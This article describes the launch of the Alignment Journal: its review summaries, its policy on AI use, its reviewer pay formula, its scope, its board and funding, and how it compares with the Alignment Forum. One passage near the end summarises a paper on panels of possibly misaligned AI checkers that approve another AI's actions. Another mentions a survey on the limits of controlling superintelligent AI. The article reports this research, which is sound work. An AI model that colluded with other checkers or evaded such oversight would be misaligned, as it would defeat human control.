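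The trial is better evidence for the summaries than for the payments. It had no comparison group of unpaid reviewers, and by April 2026 the organisers had not paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

### From submission to review summary

At the Alignment Journal, an editor first decides whether a manuscript is worth reviewing. If it is, the Journal lists it publicly and invites any researcher to volunteer as a reviewer. The editor chooses from the volunteers, people the editor finds, and people the author suggests, normally using no more than one of the author's suggestions. As on a forum, the people who volunteer are those most interested in the subject, but an editor can check that they know it. The drawback for authors is that if the Journal lists a paper and never publishes it, readers can infer that the Journal rejected it or the authors withdrew it.

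Reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion, which only they, the authors and the editors can read. Reviewers may ask the authors questions before writing a report, which could have kept the volunteer referees in 2021 from misreading Kokotajlo's post. But readers learned something from the public argument about that mistake, and the Journal's readers would not see such an exchange.

The review summary is meant to make up for this. The editor asks one reviewer to write it based on the whole discussion. Reviewers at ODYSSEY were told to aim for 150 to 500 words and to describe a paper's specific weaknesses instead of calling it weak, so that readers could judge for themselves.

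One of the ODYSSEY papers, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, is about very wide neural networks with random weights. It shows that their outputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function σ, which each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard normal distribution:

E[σ(*z*)] = 0, where *z* ~ N(0, 1).

The function tanh qualifies because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and qualifies only after that amount is subtracted. Dunbar and Aaronson propose networks with qualifying functions as a test case for a conjecture about the limits of interpretability. The reviewer explained the result and called it "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" that was nonetheless useful. Authors rarely describe their own work this way in an abstract.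 The reviewer did not sign the summary, and a junior researcher might well prefer not to make such a comment publicly about a paper by a famous complexity theorist.

Another summary, signed by Daniel Herrmann, gives readers information that a Forum score could not. It covers a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations. Demski gives conditions under which such an agent would never strictly prefer to modify itself. Herrmann warns that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, including that copies of the agent can recognise and coordinate with each other, and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics may be disappointed. He recommends the paper to people interested in updateless theory or in comparing decision theories.

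The founders picked these examples to show the format at its best. Authors also have some power over the summary, since they can withdraw a paper if they can't agree on the wording. The founders expect editors to look for a compromise, and an editor who wants to keep a good paper may press the reviewer to soften a criticism. Rejected papers stay online as preprints but get no summary, and readers would see reviewers' comments on them only if the reviewers volunteered to publish them.

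### What AI may do

The Alignment Journal's draft policy lets authors, reviewers and editors use AI freely. They remain responsible for what they write, so repeating a language model's error is as serious as repeating a colleague's. Reviewers must tick a box to disclose how they used AI. The Journal may buy a report from a specialised AI service for about $30. It would show reviewers this report only after they had submitted their own, to avoid influencing their first impressions.

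The founders' best evidence for AI reviews came from AAAI, a large AI conference, which gave one to each of 22,977 submissions for its 2026 meeting. The reviews cost less than a dollar per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. The most common criticism was that AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. Shah expected human reviewers on the Forum to have almost the opposite weakness, arguing about importance and neglecting the details. AI reports could therefore complement human ones well at the Journal, provided that reviewers still judge for themselves whether a paper matters.

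Riedel and MacKinlay prioritized using AI to find reviewers. Common matching software is trained largely on citations to identify related papers, so it can miss the connection between two groups that study the same problem in different words and never cite each other. A language model might detect the similarity. Bad suggestions do little harm, because an editor can ignore them.

AI is also likely to produce many of the bad submissions. Riedel expected editors to reject these by hand at first and to need automated help as the number grew. One reader suggested making authors pay a deposit, which they would lose if their submission was worthless. Someone replying on the Journal's side warned that this might alarm the institutions where many authors work. Riedel pointed instead to *Quantum*, a physics journal that charged about $700 but waived the fee for anyone who asked. As far as Riedel knew,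 it had not been overwhelmed by bad papers.

### What a reviewer earns

The plans of April 2026 included a tentative pay scale. For a paper of *p* pages, excluding appendices, a reviewer would earn

*q*(100 + 20*p*) + 100*w* + 300*s* dollars,

where *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, *w* is the number of weeks before the four-week deadline, and *s* is 1 if the reviewer also writes the summary and 0 if not.

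The base pay for a 20-page paper is $100 + 20 × $20 = $500. A standard review that arrives one week early earns $600. An excellent one that arrives two weeks early earns $1,000 + $200, plus $300 for the summary, for a total of $1,500. Together the two reviews would cost $2,100, well over twice the average for an ODYSSEY paper but less than the $3,000 the founders considered reasonable. They estimated that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so $3,000 would add only 1.5% to 6%.

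For this 20-page paper, a reviewer earns an extra $500 for excellence and $100 for each week saved, which seems a sensible balance for a journal that wants careful checking. But the speed bonus applies only to the first report. The founders hoped bonuses would also make reviewers answer authors quickly, but this version of the scale doesn't pay for quick answers. Slow answers were the main fault the founders had noticed at ODYSSEY.

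The amounts may have changed since then. When the Journal opened in October, it promised on its homepage to pay reviewers, with a bonus for early reviews, but gave no figures.

The tentative scale is generous by the standards of other journals that pay. Under the Journal of Finance's *Referee Honorarium Policy*, a referee gets $250 if the editor considers the report punctual and good. When the medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* tested $250 payments, the offer encouraged people to review, but editors gave the reports a median score of 75 out of 100 with or without it. Payment may therefore do more to persuade reviewers to accept than to improve their reports. The Alignment Journal would pay much more for an excellent report, which might improve quality, but only if editors can tell which reports are excellent.

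The founders listed several other ways payment could go wrong. Reviewers might resent an editor's opinion of their work, or suspect that favourable reviews earned more. Editors might be generous to friends. Academics in other fields might see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some people also can't accept payment, including many government scientists and some foreign students in the United States. The founders planned to let these people direct their fee to a charity, but admitted this was a much weaker incentive. They said they would change or drop the scheme if it had bad effects.

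Paying by the page also gives editors a reason to prefer short papers. The founders thought this could be appropriate, since long papers take more of a reviewer's time. But for a paper like "Logical Induction", which was about 130 pages long, one standard review would cost $2,700 and an excellent one $5,400 if every page counted. The founders suggested limiting the number of pages that count.

### What the Journal takes and declines

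In September 2026, the Alignment Journal published its rules for submissions. A paper should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. This could be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Reviewers judge whether the claims are correct, whether they improve understanding of intelligent systems, and whether the paper is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Strict novelty isn't essential. The Journal particularly wants negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea when the author can explain the failure. Such results were hard to publish before 2018.

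Editors reject much other work without review:

- agenda and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis
- benchmark and dataset papers
- interpretability results that report what someone found in a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of what models can or tend to do, if they bring no theoretical or conceptual advance
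- attacks and defences that do not engage with theory

The Journal would thus exclude much of what alignment researchers now produce. The shallow review of 2025 listed far more work on red-teaming and sparse coding than on agent foundations, and many researchers in the two larger groups would have to add theory to their papers or send them elsewhere. Conferences usually accept such work more readily, so the choice is consistent with the Journal's aim of filling a gap. The Journal would do less for people who write informal arguments. Turner's theorem about power-seeking would be an obvious candidate for publication, but an editor could easily reject Christiano's *What failure looks like* as an essay, despite its influence.

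Two readers questioned the scope soon after the first announcement. One thought the central problems of alignment were philosophical and asked whether the Journal would accept very speculative philosophy. Riedel answered that it could only review subjects for which it had a good editor, and that "even a slight perception of softness" could harm a new journal in a technical field. But Riedel also saw no point in a journal that left out the work that mattered, and asked for examples of philosophy it should publish. Under its September rules, the Journal welcomes moral philosophy and decision theory that bear on alignment, but is unlikely to review papers on the governance and social effects of AI for now. The other reader thought "theoretical AI safety" would be a more accurate name, because much of this research is not about giving machines human values.

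Every submission must already be on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers. The Forum isn't one of them, although a commenter in 2021 had suggested that a journal should treat its posts as preprints. An author who has only a Forum post must therefore turn it into a paper first, which can take longer than writing the post did. The Journal makes exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server won't accept. Without this exception, an unreviewed computer science survey couldn't be submitted, because a 2025 arXiv rule requires such surveys to pass peer review before they are posted.

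Authors also can't publish the same paper in another journal or conference. They may submit a conference paper if they have expanded it substantially, but adding omitted proofs is not enough. Restoring the proofs missing from the conference version of "Logical Induction", for example, would not by itself have made it eligible. A young theorist may therefore have to choose between a well-known conference with little room for proofs and a new journal with plenty.

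### The board, the money and the first submissions

The Journal announced eight senior editors in September: Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit, Seth Lazar, Daniel Murfet, Tim Rudner, Andrew Saxe and Benjamin Van Roy. They decide scholarly policy by consensus, hear appeals, and usually recruit an action editor to handle each paper. Kosoy had helped find the error in Turner's theorem on the Forum, and others work at universities such as MIT, Stanford and University College London. The board is reasonably close to what the 2021 commenter had asked for, and gives the Journal a better start than the earlier journal on general AI seems to have had.

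The seven advisers are Scott Aaronson, Paul Christiano, Vince Conitzer, Marcus Hutter, Geoffrey Irving, Victoria Krakovna and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. They do not normally handle papers. An adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman can hear complaints about the editors.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional support, and Riedel's employer, NTT Research, contributed in kind. The Journal is legally part of a nonprofit, Principles of Intelligence, but is expected to become independent later.

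A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered money in the hope of making certain kinds of research more prestigious. Riedel thought company funding was not worth the risk of bias or the appearance of it. Riedel was more open to personal donations from the companies' current or former employees, and hoped for a broad group of funders like arXiv's. But refusing company money would not remove the companies' influence. Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind, where Krakovna and Hutter also work, and Tsimerman is on OpenAI's safety team. The field is so small that the Journal could hardly avoid such people without losing much of its expertise. It therefore needs strict rules on who may handle which paper, and the founders were still deciding on these in April.

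Riedel had hoped to receive the first submissions in April at the earliest, but the Journal began inviting selected authors in September. *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026) opened submissions to everyone on 22 October.

On that day, the Alignment Journal listed four papers under review. One extends a theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain a model of their world. Another examines when optimising an imperfect stand-in for human values leads to catastrophe. A third surveys the limitations of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI. Its inclusion suggests that the editors will send a survey out for review if it has a strong enough angle.

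The fourth paper is a good example of a claim that doesn't depend on any particular model. It is about a panel of AI systems that check another AI's proposed actions, when some or all of the checkers may be misaligned. Let *u*ᵢ be what checker *i* gains from a proposal compared with a safe baseline, and let *u*₀ be what the human in charge gains. Suppose the panel approves a proposal if no more than *k* checkers object. The paper shows that this is safe exactly when, after removing any *k* checkers, one can write

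*u*₀ = Σᵢ *λᵢuᵢ* + *r*,

where the sum runs over the remaining checkers, no weight *λᵢ* is negative, and *r* is never negative for a feasible proposal. It is easy to see why the condition is sufficient. If at most *k* checkers object, remove them. The remaining checkers approved because they don't lose by the proposal, so every term on the right is at least zero and the human doesn't lose either. The condition can hold even if none of the checkers shares the human's goals. To review the paper, somebody has to check the harder half of the proof and what happens when checkers vote strategically, which few Forum readers would do unasked.

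The Journal had found three of the nine reviewers it was looking for for these four papers, and two of the papers had none yet. It had only just opened to the public, so this is little evidence of how it will do, but it shows that promising payment does not fill the places at once.

### The Forum and the Journal, job by job

The two venues do the six jobs of a publishing system in very different ways.

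| Job | Alignment Forum | Alignment Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Votes, voluntary comments and the annual review | Acceptance by editors after paid review, with a review summary |
| Distribution | Immediate, at least on LessWrong | A preprint first, then publication after review |
| Archiving | A lasting address, but the author can change the text | A fixed version with a DOI |
| Indexing | None of the tags that Google Scholar looks for | DOIs and standard identifiers for the journal and its authors |
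| Feedback | From anyone interested, and sometimes from nobody | From chosen reviewers, in private |
| Credit | Karma, links and reputation | A formal publication for authors, and signed summaries for reviewers |

The Journal's clearest advantages are in archiving and indexing, which depend mostly on following established procedures. Its advantage in certification depends on whether good reviewers accept its invitations and outsiders come to trust its decisions. Credit also takes time, because a hiring committee has no reason to value a journal it has never heard of. The concern about prestige that a commenter raised in 2021 remains reasonable until the Journal has published papers that people admire.

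The Forum remains much better for a first idea, because a researcher can post a conjecture and have an expert refute it the next day. The founders' ambitious goal for the Journal is to publish papers about a month after submission, and they didn't expect to be that fast at first. An author can also use both, by working out an argument on the Forum, turning it into a preprint and submitting it to the Journal. The Journal planned to announce on the Forum which papers were under review, in order to attract reviewers.

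Riedel and MacKinlay acknowledged that the project could fail by wasting researchers' time or becoming a bottleneck for people chasing status. They promised to publish figures on turnaround, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction, and to continue only if the community's response was positive and the editors still thought having the Journal was better than not having it. The Forum has never regularly published comparable figures on how long authors wait for expert comment or how many never get any.
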